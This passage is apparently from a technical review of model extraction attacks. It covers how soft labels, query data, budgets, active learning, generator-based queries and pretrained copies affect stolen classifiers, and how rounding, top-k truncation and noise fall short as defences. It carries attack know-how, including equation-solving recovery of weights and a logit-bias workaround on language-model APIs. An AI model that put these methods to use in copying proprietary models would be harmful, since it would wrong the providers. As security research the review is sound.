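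An attacker might find the last step harder to repeat, since the researchers chose the correction that gave the best results on the test set. The large network had also been trained on many threes, and all the digits consist of similar strokes. Still, the experiment shows that a copy can learn something about a class that is missing from the attacker's queries. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) also reports that soft labels can leak knowledge that researchers held out of the student's data.

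The benefit extends to speech recognition. Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten networks and trained a single network of the same size on the averages. One ordinary network classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly, the ten together 61.1%, and the distilled network 60.8%. The distilled network therefore kept more than 80% of the improvement, but this result reflects the combined knowledge of ten networks as well as the use of soft labels. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared probability vectors with labels directly on CIFAR images and found that using labels reduced the benefit of distillation, especially when training data were scarce.

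### Distance from the decision boundary

Soft labels also help when there are only two classes, so similarity between classes cannot be the whole explanation. With two classes, a label alone doesn't show how far the input is from the decision boundary.

Suppose an attacker wants to find where the boundary of a linear two-class model crosses the line between two inputs. If the returned probabilities give log-odds of 1.5 at one end and −0.5 at the other, the boundary is three-quarters of the way along, so two queries are enough. If the API returns only labels, a binary search needs ten more queries to narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length. In a neural network, the log-odds do not change evenly along the line, so two scores only estimate the position.

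Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, analyzed how a copy learns from a target's probabilities. They assume that both are linear models with d inputs and no bias, that the target returns exact probabilities, and that the queries come at random from a continuous distribution. The copy starts with all its weights at zero and trains to convergence by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With at least d queries, it learns exactly the target's weights. In this setting, training solves the same equations that an attacker could solve directly.

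With fewer than d queries, the copy learns only the part of the weight vector that lies in the directions the queries cover, but that can be enough for good agreement. If no input lies within a certain angle of the decision boundary, one query close enough to the direction of the target's weights makes the copy classify every input correctly. If a fraction γ of inputs are not that close, the copy can be wrong only when all n queries are among them, so the expected disagreement is at most γⁿ. With γ = 0.8 and 20 queries, that bound is about 1%, even if d = 1,000.

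The proof depends on a property that Phuong and Lampert call strong monotonicity. An extra query never increases the angle between the copy's weights and the target's when the copy trains on exact probabilities, though it can when the copy trains on labels. The result also depends on how gradient descent behaves when the weights start near zero. In a test on images of the digits 0 and 1 with 100 queries, Phuong and Lampert added random weights in directions that the queries did not cover. The altered copies fitted the training data equally well but generally agreed less with the target on new images.

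Most neural networks do not meet these assumptions. Phuong and Lampert also cover networks with several linear layers, but a single linear layer can compute anything these networks can. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) extends the bound to very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their weights during training. It reports that disagreement with the teacher fell as a power of the number of examples, and faster when training used only soft labels. The same pattern appeared in ordinary image networks trained on CIFAR, although the theory does not strictly apply to them.

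### Less noise in the training signal

A vector can also give a more stable training signal than a label. Suppose the target's probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 are correct, and the attacker has only labels drawn at random according to them. If the copy predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gradient for class 1 is −0.5 for 70% of labels and +0.5 for the other 30%. These gradients average −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.46, so the attacker would need about 525 labels to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.02. A single vector gives the same −0.20 gradient without sampling error.

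Menon, Rawat and colleagues generalized this in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (2021). They begin with an ideal teacher that returns the Bayes probabilities, which are the true probabilities of each class given the input. The loss calculated from these probabilities has the same expected value as the loss calculated from labels drawn at random from them, and its variance is never higher. The variances are equal only if the label is certain for every input or the model being trained has the same loss on every possible label.

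They tested this on artificial data with ten inputs and two classes, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. With few examples, a linear model trained on the probabilities was noticeably more accurate than one trained on labels. The gap narrowed as the number of examples rose to 500.

Real targets only estimate the true probabilities. For these, Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the training loss R̃ as an estimate of the true loss R:

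E[(R̃ − R)²] ≤ V/N + O(E‖p − p\*‖)²

N is the number of training examples, V is the variance of the loss from one example to another, p is the target's vector and p\* is the vector of true probabilities. More queries reduce the first term but not the second, which depends on how close p is to p\*. The result requires a bounded loss and separate training data for the two models, and the second condition usually holds in an extraction attack. The result is only an upper bound, so a target with poor probabilities may still produce a good copy.

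These results compare probability vectors with randomly sampled labels, but an API that returns labels normally gives the top class every time, so repeating a query leaves no random noise to remove. The error is systematic because the API returns (1, 0, 0) whether class 1 wins by a wide margin or a narrow one. This mainly affects the second term of the bound. An attacker who wants to reproduce the target's probabilities therefore cannot fix the problem by sending more queries of the same kind. For an attacker who wants only the top class, the labels are correct, and their main drawback is that each contains little information. The variance argument applies more directly to language models, which often choose tokens at random.

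Lower variance also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) says that the original argument did not explain why minimizing the distilled loss should make the student classify better, and that Yang and colleagues later provided a justification.

*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) argues that soft labels, meaning the teacher's probabilities, mainly make training faster. It studies generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, in which the teacher sees all the input numbers and the student only some of them. Given enough training, the student reaches the same weights whether it learns from the true labels or from the teacher's probabilities. But after a given number of steps, its weights vary less around that solution if it learns from the probabilities. The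 advantage depends on the variance of the labels and is negligible when the labels are nearly certain.

They also tested the idea on language models by sorting text into groups according to how uncertain GPT-2 medium was about the next token, then training GPT-2 small models on each group. Models trained on the larger model's probabilities always reached a given loss in fewer steps than models trained on the text alone, and the advantage was greatest where the next token was hardest to predict.

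Xie and colleagues conclude that distillation speeds up training but does not produce better models. This seems to contradict Menon and colleagues, who found better accuracy with small samples. The results differ largely because the data differ. Xie and colleagues prove that distillation and ordinary training reach the same result when new examples keep arriving, or when the teacher and student learn from the same fixed data set. An attacker, however, can make only a limited number of queries, and the target has learned from data the attacker never saw, so a probability vector can supply information that the attacker's own data lack. If every training step uses a new query, faster training also means fewer queries.

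### Overconfident and badly calibrated targets

These advantages shrink when the target is overconfident. If the target returns (0.9998, 0.00015, 0.00005) and the copy predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient is (−0.4998, 0.29985, 0.19995), almost the same as the (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) produced by a label alone. Raising the temperature can restore some of the difference between the vector and a label. At T = 4 the vector becomes (0.837, 0.093, 0.070), which makes the gap between classes 2 and 3 larger. This helps only if the small probabilities are meaningful and the API returned them accurately.

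Softer vectors are not always better, though. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) compared labels from a partly trained network, which spread the probability more widely, with labels from a fully trained one. The softer labels worked better with one training image per class, but labels from the fully trained network worked better with ten or fifty. For language models, *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) argues for mixing soft and hard labels, because students trained on soft labels are underconfident at some tokens and students trained on hard labels do badly at others.

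A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Overconfidence is a common form of poor calibration. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy at 0.150 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Dividing the classifier's logits by 1.9 reduced the gap to 0.021 without changing any top labels.

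Menon and colleagues showed that a teacher's calibration can matter more than its accuracy. In one experiment on artificial data, they made a teacher's probabilities too extreme or too moderate while keeping its top labels, and so its accuracy, the same. The students became less accurate in both cases. On CIFAR-100, they trained teachers with 8 to 56 layers and used each to train an 8-layer student. The deeper teachers were more accurate, but the best student came from the 14-layer teacher, whose probabilities were the most reliable.

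Calibration matters mainly to attackers who want accuracy. An attacker who wants fidelity is trying to reproduce the target's probabilities, even if they are badly calibrated, so the full vectors are by definition the right outputs to train on. But an overconfident vector still contains little usable detail.

### Label smoothing

Good calibration is not enough either, as work on label smoothing shows. This common training method moves a small part of each label's probability to the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. Smoothing makes the network less likely to become overconfident. In a CIFAR-100 experiment by Müller and colleagues, a smoothing factor of 0.05 reduced the calibration gap to 0.024.

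Label smoothing also trains the network to treat all wrong classes alike. A 2 that looks like a 3 and a 2 that looks like a 7 get similar vectors, so the information that helped the small network learn the missing digit largely disappears. Müller and colleagues found that on MNIST, smoothing could make the teacher more accurate but a student trained on its outputs less accurate.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
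|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels with dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Label smoothing without dropout | 0.59% | 0.91% |

Dropout, a form of regularization, switches off random units during training. The two teachers differed in both smoothing and dropout, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. A test on CIFAR-10 gives better evidence. Students trained by smoothed teachers did no better than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher, and sometimes did worse. Students of teachers trained on ordinary labels did better than both groups.

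Other researchers disagreed. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) found that students of smoothed teachers could be at least as accurate as other students, and argued that smoothing can help distinguish similar classes. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) traced the conflicting results to temperature. Smoothed teachers produced good students at low temperatures but worked poorly at high ones. Since the attacker chooses the temperature, a provider can't count on label smoothing to prevent copying.

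### Queries far from the training data

The target's vectors may also be less useful for inputs unlike its training data. A classifier for cats, dogs, foxes and rabbits must divide its probability among those four classes even if the input is a picture of a spreadsheet, so the result can be confident but arbitrary. Training on such vectors does little to make a copy accurate. For a faithful copy, they are still a correct record of the target's behavior, but on inputs that ordinary users rarely submit.

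The theory offers little help when the queries come from a different distribution than the one on which the copy is judged. Phuong and Lampert measure disagreement on the distribution that supplies the queries, and Menon and colleagues assume that the student is trained and judged on the same distribution. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) makes the same assumption in its formal definition of distillation and leaves different distributions as an open question. The main exception is the linear model, where d exact answers determine the weights and therefore the output on every input.

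Hinton and colleagues' experiments with digits give some idea of how much narrow queries can reduce a copy's accuracy. When they trained the small network only on the large network's vectors for sevens and eights, it got 47.3% of the test images wrong. Correcting the biases for those two classes reduced the error rate to 13.2%. That is impressive for a network that had never seen the other eight digits, but far above the 0.74% it achieved with examples of all ten.

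## What decides how good the copy is

Two attackers who get the same kind of answer from the same target can produce very different copies. One may send photographs like those the target was trained on and start from a good public model, while the other sends random pictures and starts from an untrained network. According to Zhao and colleagues, existing theory can't yet quantify how much such constraints limit extraction, so most of what researchers know comes from experiments. Many of these experiments changed several conditions at once, and their conclusions sometimes conflict.

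Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tried to separate the factors. They trained three target models on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of animals and vehicles in ten classes. SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million parameters, classified 91.76% of the test images correctly. ResNet-34, with about 21 million parameters, reached 93.61% when trained from scratch, meaning from random weights. With pretraining, also called transfer learning, it started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, and reached 97.14%.

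They then trained 180 copies of each target, one for each combination of three architectures, three image sources, five query budgets and four ways of picking queries. The targets always returned only the top label, so the form of the answers does not explain differences between the copies. Fidelity figures are for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images unless stated otherwise.

### How close the queries are to the target's task

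The source of the images made a large difference. The table gives the fidelity of one kind of copy, a pretrained ResNet-18, to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The attacker picked the queries at random from each source.

| Source of the queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own training images | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
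| CINIC-10, similar images from another data set | 71.5% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Artificial images | 66.3% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 76.2% | 77.3% |

A thousand of the target's own training images produced a better copy than 45,000 artificial ones. The attacker needed about 5,000 CINIC-10 images to match the copy made with 1,000 of the target's. An outsider rarely has the target's training set, so the CINIC-10 result is more realistic for an attacker who knows what the model is for.

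The attackers' data also affected how well they could judge their own success. For the copy trained on 45,000 artificial images, the usual check on held-back images gave a fidelity of 92.9%, but the true figure on CIFAR-10 was 77.3%. With CINIC-10, the check underestimated fidelity, giving 77.9% when the figure on CIFAR-10 was 89.6%. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the artificial images were too simple, and that an attacker does better with data more complex than the target's than with simpler data. However, they compared only two such sources, which also differed in that one contained real images and the other generated ones.

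Queries can also work when they have little to do with the target's task. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the target's training data, its architecture or what its classes mean. The attacker sends photographs from a large public collection and fine-tunes a pretrained network on the full probability vectors the target returns.

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 random ImageNet photographs against five pretrained ResNet-34 targets. The second column below gives the share of each target's classes that are also ImageNet labels.

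| Target's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy's accuracy as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 92% |
| 43 traffic signs | 0% | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
| 10 kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10) | 0% | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% |

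The original Knockoff Nets results were similar for objects (96%) and birds (89%), and somewhat better for eye disease (82%). A label in common with ImageNet was not necessary, since the traffic-sign copy did as well as the copy of the object classifier. But datasets can have similar images without sharing labels. ImageNet has no class called "dog" but contains many breeds of dog, so CIFAR-10 is closer to it than the table suggests. Retinal scans look like almost nothing in ImageNet, which may be why the eye-disease copy was the worst.

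The number of classes does not explain the results either. The copy of the 256-class target retained 97% of the target's accuracy, while the copy of the five-class target retained only 75%. Atli and colleagues found that targets with many classes were harder to copy when the API returned only labels, but the table shows no such pattern for full vectors.

Having queries that cover all the classes matters more. The CIFAR-10 target labelled few of the ImageNet photographs "deer" or "horse", and the copy was weakest on these two classes. It recognized 79% of horses, against the target's 96%, but did nearly as well as the target on cats and automobiles. In another test, Atli and colleagues sent retinal scans to the other four targets. The resulting copies were between 3.9% and 41.9% accurate, because images that all look alike draw on only a small part of what a general classifier has learned.

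### How many queries the attacker sends

More queries usually improve the copy, but each additional query helps less. When a pretrained ResNet-34 copied another pretrained ResNet-34 using the target's training images, fidelity rose from 81.8% at 1,000 queries to 90.9% at 5,000. The next 40,000 queries added only six percentage points. A SimpleNet trained from scratch gained more from a larger budget, with its fidelity to a SimpleNet target rising from 50.4% at 1,000 queries to 90.6% at 45,000.

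Using more queries can partly make up for poor data. In an experiment that Oliynyk and colleagues include in their comparison of published attacks, Correia-Silva and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.3% accurate. The copy was 90.0% accurate with about 269,000 relevant images and 94.0% accurate with 3.4 million unrelated ones. Correia-Silva and colleagues concluded that random natural images are enough for a good copy. Oliynyk and colleagues object that they used more than twelve times as many queries with the unrelated images.

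If the query data are bad enough, more queries may not improve the copy. When Oliynyk and colleagues attacked the pretrained ResNet-34 with artificial images, the ResNet-18 copy's fidelity fell from 72.1% at 5,000 queries to 70.6% at 10,000 and 69.2% at 20,000, then rose to 74.0% at 45,000.

These query budgets are tiny compared with those needed to solve for a network's weights. Here 45,000 labels were enough to copy a network of 21 million parameters with more than 93% fidelity, or roughly one query for every 470 parameters. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore prefer to count queries per training image, which here comes to 0.9. The result is also weaker, however. *Navigating the Deep* cites Jagielski and colleagues' argument that methods based on training are fundamentally limited if the aim is functional equivalence.

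### Which queries the attacker picks

An attacker with more images than queries can try to send only the most useful ones. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they pay people to label data, and they call the solution active learning. In an extraction attack, the target model provides the labels instead of people. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) worked out this connection in detail and, according to the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, applied two established active-learning approaches to decision trees, random forests, linear classifiers and support vector machines, all simpler than deep networks.

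For image networks, Oliynyk and colleagues adapted a procedure by Pal and colleagues that works in rounds.

1. The attacker sends a small random set of images and trains a first copy on the answers.
2. An algorithm called DeepFool estimates how little each remaining image would have to change for the copy to give it another label. The attacker shortlists the images that need the smallest change, since these lie closest to the copy's decision boundary.
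3. From the shortlist, a second algorithm picks images that differ from one another and from those already sent.
4. The target labels them, and the attacker trains a new copy on everything collected so far.

The procedure helped most with artificial images and a budget of 10,000 queries, where it raised a ResNet-18 copy's fidelity by 3.3 to 5.2 points, depending on the target. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries, it sometimes made the copy slightly worse. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the first copy was then too crude to rank the images. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, their optimized attacks beat random selection by less than two points when the queries came from CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10. Using CINIC-10 instead of artificial images added eleven points at 10,000 queries, far more than careful selection did.

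Orekondy and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to repeat, to choose which photographs to send. The attacker's photographs already have labels, such as dog breeds or types of furniture, arranged in a tree from general to specific. At each step, the program picks a label, sends some photographs with that label and scores the answers. The score is higher when the target is confident, when its recent answers cover a wider range of classes, and when the current copy gets the photographs wrong. Labels that score above the recent average become more likely to be picked again. An attack on a bird classifier should therefore soon stop sending photographs of dogs. Orekondy and colleagues report that this method saved queries in certain settings, though random photographs already worked well. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*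 (2026) still uses a version of it as one of its two test attacks.

Attackers can also alter images to make them more informative. Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained a rough copy on a small set of images, then used its gradients to find small changes that would move each image toward the decision boundary. They had the target label the altered images and repeated the process. This method is called Jacobian-based data augmentation, after the matrix of derivatives it uses. In one test on MNIST digits, the researchers drew the first images by hand because they assumed the attacker had none of the original data.

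Papernot and colleagues built their copies to develop inputs that would fool the target, and the copies were less suitable as replacements for it. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that copies made this way classify much less accurately than those from other attacks, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the method has succeeded only on small data sets. When Oliynyk and colleagues combined a related technique with artificial images, the change in fidelity ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.0.

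### Attacks that generate their own queries

Some attacks use no collected images and instead train a second network, the generator, to create the queries. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong et al., 2021) describes a well-known version. The generator turns random numbers into images and learns to produce those for which the target's and the copy's outputs differ most. The copy then trains on the target's outputs for these images, which removes some of the differences, and the generator learns to produce images that reveal new ones. The images need not resemble anything a person would recognize.

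The method needs a great many queries. To improve an image, the generator needs the slope of the target's output for each pixel, which the API doesn't provide. MAZE, a similar attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, estimates these slopes from extra queries, so one improvement can take several queries.

Oliynyk and colleagues list the query budgets and results of such attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned probabilities. Truong and colleagues' attack used 20 million queries, or 400 for every image in the target's training set. Its copy reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.5%, and another ten million queries raised the copy's accuracy to 89.9%. DisGUIDE (2023) also used 20 million queries, on a target about as accurate as Truong's, and its copy reached 94.0%. QUDA (2023) used 100,000 queries on a weaker target with 81.7% accuracy, and its copy reached 70.3%.

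Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to their CIFAR-10 target and obtained a copy with 88.2% accuracy. Truong and colleagues, who trained a generator from scratch to produce their queries, needed 200 times as many to reach the same accuracy, although part of the difference may come from the pretrained weights in Atli and colleagues' copy. Such a generator is therefore of little use to an attacker who can download photographs, and is more relevant when the target's inputs are hard to obtain.

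Oliynyk and colleagues argue that even an attacker without data does not need millions of queries. With active learning and 10,000 artificial images, their copy reached 78.6% fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. They call this attack data-free. The attacker collected no photographs, but the images came from Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator, and the copy started with ImageNet weights, so the attacker still benefited from the millions of photographs used to train those two models.

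### The copy's starting weights and architecture

Pretraining helps most when queries are scarce. The next table compares copies of the ResNet-34 that were trained from scratch, with the target's own training images as queries.

| Copy | Starting weights | Fidelity at 1,000 queries | Fidelity at 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | Random | 51.0% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 82.5% | 93.4% |
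| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 78.7% | 93.5% |

The pretrained copies were about 30 points ahead of SimpleNet with 1,000 queries, but two points ahead with 45,000. Some of this lead may be due to architecture rather than pretraining, because Oliynyk and colleagues did not train a ResNet copy from scratch. They mention an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which attacks were much less effective without pretrained weights, but the pretraining data in that study overlapped with the target's training data, which gave the attacker an unfair advantage.

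Pretraining also matters when copying language models. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Krishna and colleagues sent sequences of random words to models built on BERT, a pretrained language model that anyone can download. According to the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, the quality of the copies depended on transfer learning, whether the copy and target had the same architecture, and where the attacker's queries came from.

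According to the same survey, the prevailing advice was to make the copy's architecture at least as complex as the target's. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) offers some support for this, describing an experiment in which deep networks could approximate simple text classifiers but not the other way around. But the table shows that the smaller ResNet-18 made the better copy of ResNet-34 at 1,000 queries, and the larger network matched it only when it had more data. Oliynyk and colleagues now recommend choosing the copy's architecture to suit the difficulty and amount of the attacker's data instead of the target.

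So the attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture, though the copy's architecture still has some effect. When Atli and colleagues replaced the copy's ResNet-34 with VGG16, another pretrained network, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 90.1% for the traffic-sign copy and from 88.2% to 82.9% for the CIFAR-10 copy.

Researchers have disagreed more about whether a target trained from scratch is harder to copy. Atli and colleagues trained two smaller targets from scratch, one with five layers for traffic signs and one with nine for CIFAR-10, and attacked them using pretrained ResNet-34 copies and the usual ImageNet photographs. The traffic-sign copy reached 54.5% accuracy against the target's 91.5%, and the CIFAR-10 copy reached 61.4% against 84.5%. These results suggested that a company could protect a model by training it from scratch.

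Oliynyk and colleagues found no such protection. Their ResNet-18 copy reached 89.6% fidelity to a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, even though it learned only from the labels the target returned for 45,000 CINIC-10 images. The query data may explain the contradiction. If the target and the copy both start from ImageNet weights, they probably respond similarly to ImageNet photographs, so even unrelated photographs help train the copy. A target trained from scratch learns its own features, and the attacker needs relevant images to copy them.

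An experiment in the opposite direction fits this explanation. When Oliynyk and colleagues trained SimpleNet copies from scratch on 45,000 artificial images, the copies reached 68.3% fidelity to the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch but only 51.0% to the pretrained one. With the target's own training images, the gap was about one point. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained ResNet-18 copies trained on artificial images also matched the pretrained target least well.

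Oliynyk and colleagues' results only partly support their advice that attackers train the copy the way the owner trained the target. On the same 45,000 artificial images, a pretrained ResNet-18 copy reached 77.3% fidelity to a ResNet-34 target trained from scratch, nine points more than a SimpleNet copy also trained from scratch. An attacker with access to suitable pretrained weights has little reason not to use them.

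### The target's own accuracy

An accurate target is easier to copy faithfully, because copies reproduce a target's correct answers much more often than its mistakes. The ResNet-34 target trained from scratch got 9,361 of the 10,000 test images right. The best copy with the same architecture gave the same answer on 9,215 of these, or 98.4%. On the 639 images that the target got wrong, the copy repeated the mistake 135 times, or 21.1%. For the other two targets, the corresponding copies reproduced between 44% and 51% of the mistakes.

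Correct answers follow patterns that any good classifier can find in the images, while many mistakes result from accidents of the target's training. Jagielski and colleagues had already shown that random variation in training prevents an attacker from guaranteeing high fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues add that this variation mainly affects the mistakes. They describe the target's accuracy as a limit on the copy's fidelity, though the relationship is a strong tendency rather than a strict limit, since one of their ResNet-34 copies agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of the images when SimpleNet was 91.76% accurate.

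A copy can beat its target by more than that. The ResNet-34 copy described above was 96.7% accurate, three percentage points higher than its target. Unlike the target, it started with ImageNet weights. Its queries were the target's own training images, so the target presumably labeled almost all of them correctly.

Making a target model more secure may also make it easier to copy. Adversarial training teaches a model to classify images correctly even when someone has slightly altered them to fool it. In tests on three image data sets, *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) found that models trained this way could be easier to extract than ordinary ones when the attacker had few queries. The copies also inherited some of the resistance to altered images.

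### Is the attacker realistic?

Knockoff Nets assumes that the attacker has a pretrained model, an unlimited supply of varied images and an API that returns full probability vectors. Atli and colleagues found that the attack became less effective when they trained the target from scratch, used less varied queries or had the API return only labels. They also built a filter that caught most of the unrelated photographs for four of the five targets. On this evidence, the published successes depended heavily on the attacker's existing resources and on an API that returned full probability vectors and accepted unrelated images.

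Atli and colleagues still consider the threat real, because an attacker who knows what an API does can collect suitable images from search engines, public data sets and data vendors. Such images make better queries than random photographs, and no filter can reject them without also rejecting ordinary customers. Atli and colleagues therefore conclude that the strongest attacker is also plausible, and can copy complex networks without being noticed.

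Atli and colleagues argued for this attacker but did not measure how well the attack would work. Oliynyk and colleagues did, in CINIC-10 experiments that correspond to an attacker who knows the task, has images of the right kind and sees only labels. With 45,000 queries, the ResNet-18 copies reached between 87.8% and 91.8% fidelity, depending on the target. Oliynyk and colleagues also reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only 18% had tested images of this kind, while 33% had given the attacker some of the target's original data and 49% had used unrelated images.

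Some papers still give the attacker very good data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* divides each data set into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing, so the attacker's queries come from the same source as the target's training data. This is convenient for comparing attacks, but it probably overstates how well an outsider would do.

The need for a pretrained model is a weaker objection, since anyone can download one and use it without making any queries. Relevant data are harder to get in some fields than in others. Photographs of animals and vehicles are common, but images of a rare disease or a factory's own products may be almost impossible to find. Most of the experiments above used CIFAR-10 or similarly familiar subjects, so they provide little evidence about extraction when relevant images are scarce.

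### What the copy saves

How much an attacker saves depends on what they would otherwise need to train a similar model. Someone who already had the target's images with correct labels would gain very little from the API. An attacker with plenty of unlabeled images saves the cost of labeling, which can be most of the expense when it requires expertise, as it does for bird species or medical scans.

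The target's labels can be almost as useful for training a copy as the correct ones. A SimpleNet copy trained on 45,000 labels from the ResNet-34 trained from scratch was 90.5% accurate, compared with 91.8% for the SimpleNet that Oliynyk and colleagues trained on the correct labels. However, the queries were the target's own training images, and its labels for new images would contain more mistakes.

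An attacker who receives full probability vectors may not need relevant images at all. Atli and colleagues attacked a bird classifier trained on 5,994 photographs, each labeled with one of 200 species. Their copy kept 92% of the classifier's accuracy but needed 100,000 queries, about 17 times the number of images used to train the original. The query images all came from a public collection, and no expert had to label them. Orekondy and colleagues attacked a popular commercial image-analysis service and obtained what they call a reasonable copy for as little as $30.

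That price covers the queries but not the attacker's work in choosing a network, training it and checking the result. Unrelated photographs were also least effective for diabetic eye disease, the task where expert labels are likely to be most expensive. The copy's accuracy was 53.5% against the target's 71.1%, so an attacker who wanted a medically useful copy would probably still have to obtain many retinal scans.

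## Rounded, truncated and altered scores

Many customers need to know how sure a model is, so a provider may not want to return only labels. It can instead return coarser scores, or scores deliberately altered to make a copy trained on them less accurate. The milder measures barely affect honest customers, but they also do little to stop an attacker.

### Fewer decimals

The three-query attack on a logistic regression model used probabilities with four decimal places. If the API rounded them to two places, it would return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The corresponding log-odds are 0.490, 2.442 and −0.490, which give weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of about 0.49, instead of 2, −1 and 0.5. On the input (1, 1), the copy returns 0.812 and the target returns 0.818. The decision boundary hardly moves, partly because the rounding errors happen to cancel in this example.

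Rounding to two decimal places loses more information about the log-odds when the score is near 0 or 1. A reported 0.50 means log-odds between −0.02 and 0.02, but a reported 0.98 means log-odds anywhere from 3.66 to 4.18. A probability of 0.996 becomes 1.00, which gives no usable equation. An attacker can avoid the problem by choosing inputs that score near 0.5, or recover the lost precision with extra queries. If the reported score changes from 0.62 to 0.63 somewhere between two inputs, the exact probability at that point is 0.625. Each query at the midpoint halves the interval that contains the point, so 20 queries narrow it about a millionfold.

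Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax models, the multi-class form of logistic regression. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their equation-solving attack. BigML already reported only five decimals, while Amazon reported 16 significant digits. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies less accurate, but the attack still did far better than one that used labels alone.

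Decision trees were more sensitive to rounding, because the attack on them uses the confidence value to tell leaves apart. Two leaves with the same label and confidences of 0.8731 and 0.8694 look identical once both are rounded to 0.87. On two of the classification trees that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, rounding did not weaken the attack until only two decimals were left. On the others, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened it. Rounding the confidence made no difference for trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identified the leaf.

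When an attacker trains a copy on the scores, rounding has more effect if the target is confident. The probabilities for the photograph in the first section were 0.781, 0.174, 0.039 and 0.005, which round to 0.78, 0.17, 0.04 and 0.01. Rounding changes each score, and the gradient for each logit, by at most 0.005. But a vector such as (0.9998, 0.00015, 0.00005) becomes (1.00, 0.00, 0.00), which contains no more information than the label.

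### Top-k scores

If an API returns only the top two scores for the same photograph, the attacker knows that fox and rabbit share about 0.044 but not how much each class has. If the attacker splits this evenly, each class gets 0.022, but the target gave fox 0.039 and rabbit 0.005. The training signal is off by about 0.017 for these two classes and exact for cat and dog. Truncation removes more information when the target spreads probability over many classes. If a classifier of 200 bird species gives its top two species 0.3 and 0.1, the attacker can't see how the remaining 0.6 is divided among the other 198.

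Equation solving also works on truncated scores, but it takes more queries. With ten classes, a full vector gives nine independent equations, and the top two scores give only one. The attacker also has to find inputs that bring every class into the top two. Some language-model APIs have let users get around the limit by adding a bias to the logits of chosen tokens.

### Random noise

A provider can also add a random number to each score. If it draws a new number every time, an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers, and 100 repeats reduce the noise tenfold. The provider can prevent this by always adding the same number for the same input. Even then, some errors raise scores and others lower them, so they partly cancel out when the attacker trains a copy of the model.

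Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested random noise as one of several defences for image classifiers in *Prediction Poisoning*. To push the copy's accuracy below 70%, they had to add so much noise that the target's accuracy fell by tens of percentage points. The same was true when they trained the target with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one training record.

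Tramèr and colleagues had already explained why that kind of privacy does not prevent copying. A training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero reveals nothing about anyone in the data, yet an attacker can recover the weights with a few queries. They suggested applying differential privacy to the model's parameters instead, but left open how to do so.

### Changes that keep the top class

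Deliberate changes to the scores can do more damage than random ones of the same size. In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed a defence called the reverse sigmoid. According to Orekondy and colleagues, it makes the probabilities more even and reduces the differences between the other classes, but keeps the top class the same. It might turn (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) into something like (0.40, 0.31, 0.29). At one setting on MNIST digits, the altered vectors had an average entropy of 3.02 bits, close to the 3.32 bits of ten equally likely classes.

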